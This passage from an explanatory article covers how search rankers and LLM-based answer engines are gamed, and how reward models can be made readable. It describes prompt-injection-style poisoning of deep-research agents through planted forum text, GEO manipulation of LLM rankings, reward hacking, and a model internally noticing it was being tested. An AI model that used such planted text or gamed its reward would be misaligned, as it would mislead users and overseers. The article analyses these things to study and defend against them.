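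The government has appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that it wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9.

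Google faces a similar order in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, it must give rival search engines anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. The dataset it had offered since March 2024 left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this removed more than 90% of distinct queries. The data was also four and a half months old on average by the time buyers received it.

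On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to provide far more detailed daily records and to include AI chatbot providers among the recipients, who must accept contracts and audits. The records of rare queries could be particularly revealing, because these queries get few clicks and the order of their results depends more on Google's features other than clicks.

Google challenged the order in court in late September and asked for it to be suspended (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). In public it objected mainly on privacy grounds. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its complaint that it would have to share people's search history "without sufficient anonymization." If Kim was right about search records, the data could also reveal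 more about Google's ranking than the 2024 leak did, even if it contained no curves or weights.

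## Are learned rankers harder to game?

Richardson and colleagues predicted in 2006 that learned rankers would be harder to game than PageRank, because a spammer would have to fake many features at once, perhaps without knowing what they were. Researchers have since tested such claims in ranking competitions, where people or language models edit pages to win. Several of these experiments compare two of four systems: a keyword formula, a learned ranker over designed features, a neural ranker, and a language model that picks sources. Together the experiments cover all four, but none set the same editors against all of them.

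### Students against LambdaMART

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students from a university course compete for high rankings on three queries each, usually with five students per query, over eight rounds. The students wrote plain-text pages of up to 150 words and earned credit toward their grade for ranking high. LambdaMART, a learned ranker, ordered the pages using features of their text. The students didn't know how the pages were ranked, but after each round they saw every competitor's page and the order of the results. Human annotators flagged keyword-stuffed pages so that the ranker could penalize them, and an exact copy of someone else's page was ranked last.

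The students did well without knowing the ranker's features. Those who lost made their pages more like the previous winner's, which moved features they had never heard of, such as the ratio of common words to other words, toward the winner's values. This pattern was so regular that the researchers could predict the next winner without running the ranker. Their model used only how each losing page had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. When first place changed hands, the model picked the right page about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess.

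Copying the winner also makes sense in theory. Suppose the query's words make up 4% of a losing page and 8% of the winning one, and the pages are otherwise equal. If the score has a single peak, rising to some best percentage and then falling, that percentage must be above 4%. Cutting query words can't help, and moving toward 8% is the safest change. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) treats keyword rankers as having such a peak, since repeating the query's words helps in moderation. LambdaMART's scores can have many peaks, but the students' strategy still worked on it.

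Hiding the features gave LambdaMART little protection, because competitors could see from its results what it rewarded. Copying the winning page is less effective on the real web, because a site owner can copy its wording but not its links or years of clicks. The competition left those features out.

### Weighted sums against trees

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018), Goren, Kurland and colleagues re-ranked the students' pages with two rankers trained on the same data. One was LambdaMART and the other was RankSVM, which learns a weighted sum of features. The top page changed from one round to the next 60% of the time with LambdaMART and 40% of the time with RankSVM. RankSVM's rankings were also slightly more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance.

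Small edits to a page can sharply change the score from a decision tree. If the tree splits on whether the word match is above 0.6, raising the match from 0.50 to 0.59 adds nothing at that split, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 adds the split's full amount. In a weighted sum, the same change in a feature always changes the score by the same amount.

The comparison is somewhat biased against LambdaMART, because the students had been editing their pages to rank well under a LambdaMART ranker. Stability also differs from resistance to gaming, since a ranker that ignored every edit would be perfectly stable but would never reward an improvement. Annotators judged 87% of all pages in the competition relevant, so the edits that changed the order often did no serious harm, although the share of relevant pages fell as the rounds went on.

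Both rankers became more stable with stronger regularization, a standard way of keeping a model simple so that it doesn't fit the quirks of its training data. RankSVM's version penalizes large weights. If w is the list of weights and v is the change that an edit makes to a page's features, then:

|change in score| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The weights 5, 3 and 1 from the laptop example have a length of 5.9. RankSVM is trained to give the better page in each pair a lead of at least 1. With these weights, an edit needs a size of at least 1/5.9, or 0.17, to erase a lead of 1. If weights with a length of 3 could produce the same lead, the edit would need a size of at least 0.33. Halving every weight doesn't raise this minimum, because it halves the lead as well.

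For LambdaMART, regularization means fewer trees with fewer end points. On the students' pages, stronger regularization made both rankers more accurate as well as more stable. On a large web collection, RankSVM's accuracy peaked when its weight vector had a length of about 5, and shrinking the weights further lowered it. An engineer can therefore make a ranker more stable without losing accuracy, but only up to a point. Goren and colleagues conjecture that, for every learned ranker, the more its formula depends on its particular training sample, the less stable its rankings will be.

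### The same editor against a neural ranker

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues replaced the student editor with GPT-4o. They gave it a page, a query and some past rankings, and told it to raise the page's rank while keeping the text very similar. They tried 192 versions of the prompt and reported on two that worked well against both LambdaMART and E5. E5 is a neural ranker that compares embeddings, much as Google's RankEmbed does.

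The researchers scored each edit by the share of the possible climb it achieved, so moving a page from fourth place to third scores one third. The two prompts scored 0.35 and 0.32 against LambdaMART, and 0.24 and 0.34 against E5. Neither ranker was clearly harder to climb. The small gap in the averages is weak evidence of a difference, because the queries and the number of rival pages also differed between the two tests.

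Some of these ranking gains were legitimate. In a live contest on E5, annotators marked 80% of the model's pages as relevant, compared with about 65% of the competing students' pages. The instruction to stay close to the original text probably helped keep the model's pages relevant, but a spammer would leave it out.

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) went further and trained the editor on the ranker's results. They let copies of Mistral, a small language model, compete on 450 queries for 30 rounds each. After every round they recorded the top page as preferred and the bottom page as rejected. They then trained Mistral to produce edits like those in the preferred pages more often. The ranker served as a reward model, although it gave only the order of the pages and no scores.

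The trained model then competed on 50 new queries against four untrained models. Chance alone would give it first place in 20% of rounds.

| Ranker used in the test | Wins after training on E5 | Wins after training on Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 60% | 50% |
| E5, version trained on labeled data | 27% | 44% |
| Contriever | 28% | – |
| BM25 | 29% | 58% |

The model trained on E5 lost most of its advantage on every other ranker, including a close relative of E5, so it had mainly learned what E5 happened to reward. The model trained on Contriever, another neural ranker, kept its advantage and did best on BM25, which wasn't used in its training. A policy can therefore learn either narrow tricks or general skill from a ranker, and the researchers couldn't tell in advance which it would learn from a given ranker.

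Before training, Mistral was the weakest of the four models tested. In the first round of the contests, the trained version's pages were also significantly more relevant than its rivals'. By round 30, the untrained models had largely caught up, again because the pages grew more alike.

### Small edits and language-model rankers

In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared keyword, learned and neural rankers on five tests, including unfamiliar types of query, altered queries and pages that people had edited to rank higher. The neural rankers were usually less robust than the others, though some did better on two of the five tests. The quality of those built on pretrained language models such as BERT varied least from query to query, which is some further evidence against Norvig's fear of catastrophic errors.

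Pages written to game a ranker can fool it even if it ranks ordinary pages well. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that subtle, harmless-looking insertions can systematically change how a language model orders pages, though the experiments used a simplified ranking system. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested product recommendations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Adding optimized text to a product's entry put that product first in 80% of trials and in the top five in 91%. Stronger models have since replaced all four and may be harder to manipulate.

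The same experiments showed that the models' recommendations still depended largely on the order in which the search engine had returned the products. So a language model that picks sources inherits the older ranker's weaknesses and adds its own, such as a preference for machine-written text. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes this preference as a bias that could push human writing down the results.

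Visitors can see keyword stuffing unless the spammer hides it, and an engineer can limit how much repeated words raise a page's score, as BM25's saturation does. But an edit that sways a neural ranker may read like ordinary prose, and there is no matching feature for an engineer to turn down. The engineer has to put a filter in front of the ranker or retrain it, and retraining may fix only the cases that someone has collected.

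*CHASE* (2026) simulated what happens when everyone writes for a language-model ranker. A Google model ranked the pages, an OpenAI model rewrote them to rank higher, and an Anthropic model judged their quality. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features the ranker rewarded became a poorer guide to quality, though the effects varied a lot by subject. The ranker never changed, so the rewriting alone caused this decline, as Goodhart's law would predict. A language model judging quality may favor some of the same features as the ranker, in which case the simulation would understate the decline.

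### Generative engine optimization

Search companies and chatbots now answer many questions by running a search and writing a reply with citations. In 2023 Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization," or GEO, for changing content so that such a system cites or repeats it. They found that an authoritative tone, quotations, citations and statistics could affect which sources appeared in the answers. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) reports that the best tactics raised a source's visibility by up to 40%.

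Like SEO, GEO includes some legitimate ways to improve a page. Adding a relevant statistic can make the page more useful, but making its tone more confident adds no information.

Old search spam had to get a page to the top of the results and then persuade the people who visited it. *GEOHunter* points out that spam aimed at generative engines needs no human reader, because the engine reads the planted pages and repeats their claims. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a journalist described spending 20 minutes making a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. The page was entirely false and ranked the journalist first. Presumably few honest pages covered that subject, so the test resembled the rare queries on which even a weak spam page could rank well. Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, told the journalist that tricking chatbots was "much easier" than tricking Google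 had been two or three years earlier.

Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as a form of spam. It finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and it can lower a site's rank or remove it from the results. Google added the wording in 2026. That May, *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google said the change only clarified existing rules. The first spam update under the new wording followed in June, and *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) described the obstacles to enforcement. Another update came in August, but outsiders can't easily tell how much either one affected AI answers.

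### Thirteen words on someone else's page

The main obstacle is that the spammer may not own a website. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied three systems with public code that run many searches and combine the results into a long report with citations. They asked the systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were on sites where anyone can post, most often Reddit. The systems also kept retrieving the same few pages. One retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons.

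One comment in the right place can therefore reach many users, however they phrase their questions. The researchers simulated this by intercepting the search results and adding about 13 words to the short excerpt from one frequently retrieved page. In one case, the added text recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the finished report called the restaurant "highly recommended."

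The altered page turned up in 57 to 76% of runs, depending on the system, and the report named the invented business or product in 38 to 51% of those runs. Overall, 22 to 37% of reports repeated the planted recommendation. In another test with the full text of Reddit threads, a longer planted passage made up at most 4% of everything retrieved, yet 30 to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread repeated it.

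Results varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance company got into most of the reports it could reach, but an invented cryptocurrency got into at most 30%. The most resistant system selected only the three passages most relevant to each part of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The researchers didn't attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing falsehoods on the live web, but they did count those systems' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12% of its citations from sites where anyone can post, while OpenAI's Deep Research took only 3 out of 748. A company can therefore block most attacks of this kind by choosing sources differently, unless its system also reads such pages without citing them.

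Google's penalties work poorly against recommendations planted in forum comments. The penalties apply to sites, and demoting a Reddit thread punishes everyone who posted in it. Google's spam policy lists forum comments with optimized links as link spam, but a planted recommendation doesn't need a link. Blog software could make comment spam less effective with the "nofollow" tag because search engines were counting links. A language model processes the comment's text, and there is no equivalent tag to mark sentences it should ignore.

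### Cost, visibility and repair

Exploits have become easier to find. A link farm needed domains and hosting, and a content farm needed writers. Mordo and colleagues needed a small language model, 450 queries and a ranker they could consult as often as they liked. Google doesn't give spammers that kind of access to its ranker, so its secrecy still makes exploits harder to find. But the text that Zhang and colleagues planted worked even though they didn't know the model, its instructions or the user's exact question. They needed only ordinary searches to see which pages kept coming up.

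Exploits have also become harder to detect. Some earlier attacks on neural systems left gibberish, which a filter could catch by measuring how improbable the text was. Zhang and colleagues tried three filters of this kind and found that planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so the filters would have removed real people's comments first. Checking the finished reports didn't help either, because the planted recommendation changed little of the text.

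The remaining defenses have drawbacks. Having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61%, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much planted text it would catch. Blocking all sites open to public posting stops this attack, but it also removes advice from people who have cancelled the subscription or eaten at the restaurant. Blocking lowered measured quality by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the researchers doubted that the scale could detect what was missing, so we don't know how much quality blocking really loses.

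A readable feature can be repaired precisely. Google's policy on borrowed reputation is an example. In the European Economic Area, Google may treat an outsider's pages as separate from the site that hosts them. The pages then rank on their own merits, and the rest of the site keeps its score.

One proposal would give engineers some of this control over a language model that picks sources. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes an engine that consults a written library of experience about unreliable sources before it cites anything. The engine then keeps each search result, holds it as fallback support, or rejects it. People could read and correct such a library, much as engineers edit a feature. But a language model still has to apply it, and a spammer can try to fool that model too.

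Nobody has published a comparison of how long it takes to repair a particular exploit in a neural ranker and in a readable one. Google does respond to spam more often now. It released four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026, the last two 37 days apart, whereas Panda took about three years to build. But an update can adjust existing defenses, while Panda needed a new kind of feature, so the pace of updates is weak evidence of how quickly Google could handle a new kind of attack.

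The best recent figures on results come from Ray. Many software companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first, hoping that AI answers will repeat the ranking. Ray checked 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited such a list, 83% of them did not recommend the company that wrote it. In *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, Rijo (2026) also reported that citations of these lists fell 38%. He noted that Ray sells help to companies that Google has penalized, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.

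The figures suggest that the trick now seldom works, but they don't show that Google fixed anything in its language models. Google may have demoted the lists in ordinary search, so that fewer of them reached its AI. The 83% also has no comparison group, and some of these companies might not have been recommended without their lists either. The other 17% of answers still recommended the company that had put itself first.

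## Which reward models have features that people can read and edit?

An ordinary reward model is about as hard to read as a neural ranker. Its last step is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + wₙ · hₙ + b

The h values are the model's internal activity at the end of the answer, the w values are learned weights, and b is a constant. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model, has 4,096 h values. An engineer could change any of the weights, but the h values have no names, so it's hard to tell which weight to change.

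To repair a reward model trained on human preferences, engineers usually have to change its training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from OpenAI, where annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some annotators preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward giving that number wherever the user lives. Fixing this would require relabeling the answers or collecting new ones.

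### Cutting the weight on length

If the features had names, engineers could fix some problems directly. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and length, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 3. Users complain about padding, so an engineer cuts the weight on length from 3 to 1.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Length | Reward with length weight 3 | Reward with length weight 1 |
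|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Short answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

The long answer loses 1.8 points and the short one loses 0.4, which puts the short answer ahead. Any length weight below about 2.1 would have given the same ranking.

This removes the reward for padding only if length affects no other feature. Suppose the completeness detector learned from raters who mistook length for completeness, and padding accounts for 0.3 of the long answer's completeness score of 0.7. The padding then still adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points through the completeness feature, as much as the length feature now adds.

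Several teams have built reward models with named features. These models differ in who chose the features, what detects them, who set the weights and what an engineer can change.

### Named quality scores

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, gives each answer 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took these features from eight existing datasets in which people or language models had rated answers, so the people who made the datasets had effectively chosen the features. The team then learned a detector for each feature by fitting a weighted sum of an existing reward model's internal activity to the ratings for that feature.

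A second, smaller network uses only the prompt to give each score a nonnegative share of the total weight. Safety should get a large share when a request could lead to a dangerous answer, and helpfulness should get most of the weight for a math question.

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem of hidden length. Most of their scores rose with verbosity, and since the shares couldn't be negative, no mixture of the scores could cancel the effect. They therefore subtracted a penalty from each score before mixing:

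adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity

The adjustment subtracts λ times the verbosity score from another score, such as helpfulness. Each score has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If λ is 0.5, a long answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.35, while a short answer with 0.7 and 0.3 drops to 0.55 and ranks higher. The penalty also lowers the scores of answers that need to be long, and the correlation may return on answers unlike those in the reference dataset.

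RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers. ArmoRM got 89.0 on it, and the ordinary reward model it was built from got 83.6. ArmoRM did much better on reasoning and difficult chat questions, but slightly worse on easy chat. It was also trained on more kinds of data, so the named scores may not explain all of the improvement.

An engineer can read all 19 scores and their shares for any answer, but can't make honesty count for less by lowering a single weight, because the second network sets a new weight for every prompt. The engineer would have to rescale the honesty score itself or change its penalty. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that people could steer, but their experiments measured only its accuracy.

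### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, also from 2024, cover only when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. People write each feature as a statement about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's morals. A judge, which Mu and colleagues call a grader, reads the answer and may reply only "yes" or "no" to each statement. The feature's value is the probability that the judge gives to "yes." Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate when answering specific questions like these than when applying a whole policy at once.

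There are 20 features for requests the policy should refuse outright, 23 for those it should decline with sympathy, such as requests for methods of self-harm, and 18 for those it should answer. Some features combine the judge's scores for several statements. If the judge gives 0.95 to "refuses," 0.9 to "apologizes" and 0.2 to "judgmental," the answer's value as an ideal refusal is 0.95 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68. The software then rescales the values for ideal, less good and unacceptable answers so that they add up to 1.

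An algorithm sets the weights, using example responses that a language model writes to specification. For a request that the policy should refuse, the language model might write one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules already determine how these should rank, so nobody has to compare them by hand, and the algorithm looks for weights that produce that ranking.

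The total reward is:

R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

The φ values are the features. R_helpful comes from an ordinary, opaque reward model trained only to recognize helpful answers. If that model scores a forbidden answer 4 points above an allowed one and the rules penalize it by only 3, the forbidden answer still scores higher. Fitting the weights is meant to prevent this, but it can do so reliably only for cases that resemble the examples.

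To edit the reward, engineers add or rewrite a statement, change the ranking rules, generate new examples and refit the weights. For the hotline problem, they could add the statement "The answer gives a phone number for the wrong country." They would need some hand-labeled answers to check that the judge understands the new statement, but they wouldn't need to collect preferences again.

### Rubrics

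A rubric also asks a judge yes-or-no questions, but usually has a different list for each prompt. The reward in Gunjal and colleagues' method is:

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. "Pitfall" criteria are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation," so an answer that avoids the error earns the weight. If a rubric's only criterion is "matches the correct answer," the formula becomes the right-or-wrong reward that developers use for math problems.

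Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts, but it also makes an edit to one criterion change the value of all the others. For example, the rubric with one item of each kind has weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 2.9. Halving the weight for "Important" to 0.35 reduces the total to 2.55. An answer that misses only the "Important" item then rises from 0.76 to 0.86, as intended, but an answer that misses only the "Essential" item falls from 0.66 to 0.61, even though that item's weight is still 1.0.

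Rubrics are easy to read one at a time but hard to edit as a collection. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, or roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria in each field. Deleting a bad criterion repairs the reward for only one prompt. If thousands of rubrics contain slightly different wordings of a criterion that rewards padding, an engineer would need a program, probably another language model, to find and rewrite them all.

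When Gunjal and colleagues used a single rubric for every prompt, its generic criteria missed what particular questions required, although one rubric would be much easier to maintain. They also found that fixed weights gave more control but could be "brittle." In their other version, the judge weighs the criteria itself, so an engineer can edit each criterion's wording and importance label but can't set how much it counts.

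*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every prompt, criteria written for each prompt, and criteria that change as the policy learns. The last kind can keep up with a policy's new behavior but may drift from what people originally wanted. Shan and Shao also point out that the wording and format of a rubric can affect the scores. An engineer who rewrites a criterion only to make it clearer may change the reward by accident.

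### Features found by an algorithm

With a sparse autoencoder, an algorithm finds the features first and someone names them afterwards. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used one to build a reward model called SARM, in three stages:

1. They ran 50 million passages of ordinary web text through Llama 3, a language model, and recorded its internal activity halfway through the network, at the ends of sentences.
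2. They trained the autoencoder to rewrite each record as a list 16 times as long, with nearly all its values set to zero, from which it could reconstruct the original record. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
3. They removed the upper half of the language model, gave each feature a weight, and trained these weights and the lower half of the model on pairs of answers, with the autoencoder itself frozen.

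The reward is then a plain weighted sum:

r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features. The formula has the same form as the last step of an ordinary reward model, but each answer's score depends on a couple of hundred active features that people can try to name, instead of 4,096 unnamed numbers.

Zhang and colleagues had too many features to name by hand, so they collected pieces of text that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the pieces had in common. A feature labeled "Calculations and programming" has a positive weight, and one labeled "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight. Training used only people's choices between answers, with no labels for either concept.

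On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, SARM did better than the ordinary reward models it was compared with:

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Not public | 72.3 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 70 billion | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM, smaller versions | 2.0 and 2.7 billion | 62.5 and 64.2 |

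Skywork-Llama-8B is the fairest comparison because SARM was trained on Skywork's preference data. SARM scored 1.8 points higher, mostly because of questions with several equally good answers, but it was slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size and trained that, SARM's score fell to 68.4, so the features seem to help.

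In search, the additive models that Zhuang and colleagues tested at Google were readable, but they trailed LambdaMART in accuracy by several points. SARM did not lose accuracy in this way, probably because half a language model produces the features in its weighted sum. Zhuang's models could use only features that people had designed, while training can adjust the network that produces SARM's features. However, only the last step of SARM is as readable as Zhuang's curves.

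Halving a feature's weight in SARM halves its contribution wherever it is active and changes nothing elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the benchmark's answers again. Scores rose clearly for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else.

This is a promising result for one feature. But "everything else" combined bad answers to safety questions with all the answers on other subjects, which might have hidden a rise in the scores of the bad safety answers. The experiment also measured only scores, and nobody trained a policy on the edited model. An undesirable preference could be harder to remove if it is spread over many features. For example, if 30 of the 192 active features reward length in some way, lowering one weight won't do much.

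### How much an edit changes

All four designs use neural networks to detect features, so a person can read the feature names and the final sum but can't fully check how a feature got its value. The designs differ more in how much of the training an edit affects.

| Design | Who chose the features | Who set the weights | What one edit affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Makers of rating datasets | A network, separately for each prompt | All prompts, by varying amounts |
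| Rule-based rewards | People | An algorithm, following people's rules | All requests of the same type |
| Rubrics | Language models, using reference answers | People, for each of four labels | One prompt, or every prompt if a label's weight changes |
| SARM | An algorithm | An algorithm | Every answer in which the feature is active |

Rule-based rewards come closest to Google's approach, in which people define each signal and an algorithm usually fits its curve. They work best when a company can state its rules precisely, as it often can for refusals. Writing such rules for every quality of a good essay would be much harder.

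### Looking inside an existing reward model

Many reward models have no named features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining these models. The software does part of what Google's debugging window does for a search ranking.

The software works because a language model builds up its internal activity by adding the outputs of its layers. Skywork's reward model has 32 layers with two parts each, so its reward splits exactly into 64 contributions, plus one from the input and a constant. For a pair of answers, an engineer can see where in the network the preference appears. In Skywork's model, the difference in reward reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this happened after roughly 64 to 78% of the layers, depending on the subject.

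These contributions belong to parts of the network, such as the last layer's second part, rather than to qualities that an engineer can judge to be good or bad. They also poorly predicted what would happen if a part changed. Nadaf tested this by swapping a part's activity between the better and the worse answer and measuring how much the reward moved. On one pair about helpfulness, the three largest contributions came from the last three layers, but the largest effects came from swapping activity in the first two layers, which process the words that all later layers depend on.

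The correlation between the parts' rankings by contribution and by effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork's model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, whereas it would be close to 1 if contributions predicted effects. Nadaf ran this test on only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact figures mean little, but none of the six pairs showed a strong match. An engineer therefore can't safely repair a network by removing whichever part contributes most. SARM's arithmetic still holds, because changing a weight in a final sum has a known effect on the score.

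reward-lens can also look for concepts. It compares the internal activity for texts that differ in some quality, such as how much they agree with the user, and treats the average difference as that concept's direction. Adding more of this direction to the model's activity shows whether the concept raises the reward. In Skywork's model, "agreement" raised it more than "helpfulness" did, and "verbosity" came in between. That is the kind of warning an engineer would want before training a chatbot on the model.

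Nadaf proposes removing such a concept from the reward model's final weights, but hasn't tried it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a simpler edit that leaves the reward model alone:

new reward = r − λ · s

The score s measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted concept. It can come from a sparse autoencoder's feature or from a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept in a model's internal activity. If an answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 2, and the weight λ is 0.5, the new reward is 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. Like rule-based rewards, this method adds a readable feature to an opaque score. Adding the weighted score instead of subtracting it rewards the concept.

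Bhalla and colleagues examine the preference data to decide which concepts to correct. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are significantly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. In Dolci, a common open dataset, they found signs that a model might learn flattery and weaker safeguards. Engineers can then correct a bad preference before they train any policy on it.

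### Can the labels be trusted?

A feature's name may not match what its detector responds to. In search too, Google's early click feature partly measured which result was listed first. Engineers could find and fix that fault because they knew exactly how the software calculated the feature. Nobody can read a definition of "helpfulness" in a neural network, so engineers have to infer it from examples.

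The same feature name can mean different things in different sets of training ratings. ArmoRM has two scores called helpfulness, one trained on ratings from about 200 human annotators in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4. The annotators and GPT-4 followed different instructions, and Wang and colleagues kept the two scores separate because they didn't measure the same thing. An engineer who wants to raise the weight on helpfulness has to choose between them.

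For rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand and compared their labels with the replies of judges of four sizes. The smallest judge was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. The next two reached 68% and 75%, and the largest reached 94%. The statements had the same names for every judge, but an engineer could learn almost nothing from the smallest judge's "judgmental" feature about whether an answer was judgmental. If its errors were independent, even the largest judge would get 20 statements in a row right only about 27% of the time.

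SARM's labels have had less testing, and some look doubtful. The feature that GPT-4o labeled "Ethical considerations" was active on a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, which fits the label, but also on a line inviting the user to ask further questions. "Polite advice" might describe it about as well. If so, an engineer who raised its weight to get more ethical answers would also reward friendly sign-offs. Another feature, labeled "Derogatory and offensive," was active on tips for living under an alias.

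GPT-4o wrote these labels from text that had activated the feature, which can't show what the feature misses. A label can also fit the clearest examples and still be wrong for most of the answers that activate the feature. Suppose 2% of answers contain flattery, and a "flattery" feature is active on 90% of those and on 5% of all other answers. Then 1.8% of all answers contain flattery and activate the feature, while 4.9% activate it without containing flattery. If the feature were penalized, nearly three quarters of the answers affected would contain no flattery.

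Nadaf found that adding "confidence" in Skywork's model raised the reward by nearly as much as adding "hedging" did, though the two are close to opposites. All six concepts Nadaf tried raised the reward. Their directions may share a property that isn't reflected in their names, such as being typical of a carefully written answer. When Nadaf gave the same model pairs of texts that differed in confidence, it scored the less confident texts higher. That test used only two pairs, so it doesn't settle which result is right, but an engineer who relied on either result alone could easily change the weight in the wrong direction.

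Interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining neural networks completely. Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad behavior and investigating its causes. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

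Lindsey gave practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need tools to look inside the models. These tools are useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, but not yet reliable enough to be its main defense. An engineer who edits a reward through a labeled feature similarly depends on the label being accurate.

One newer tool doesn't use a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and didn't explicitly reward true or understandable descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6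 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions could help an engineer discover that a reward model favors flattery. But they have no weights to adjust, so the engineer would still need a feature or a probe to correct the reward.

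## What happens when a policy is trained against readable features?

Researchers first measured reward hacking carefully on opaque reward models. In the experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score, given by a large reward model that stood in for people, rose and then fell as training continued. It followed a simple formula:

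true score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far training has moved the policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks when d is about 4.5 and returns to its starting value when d is about 12. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Cutting b to 0.3 would move the peak to about d = 10.

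The policy must have reached answers on which the errors were larger or of a different kind, because independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall. With such errors, a higher score still means higher expected quality.

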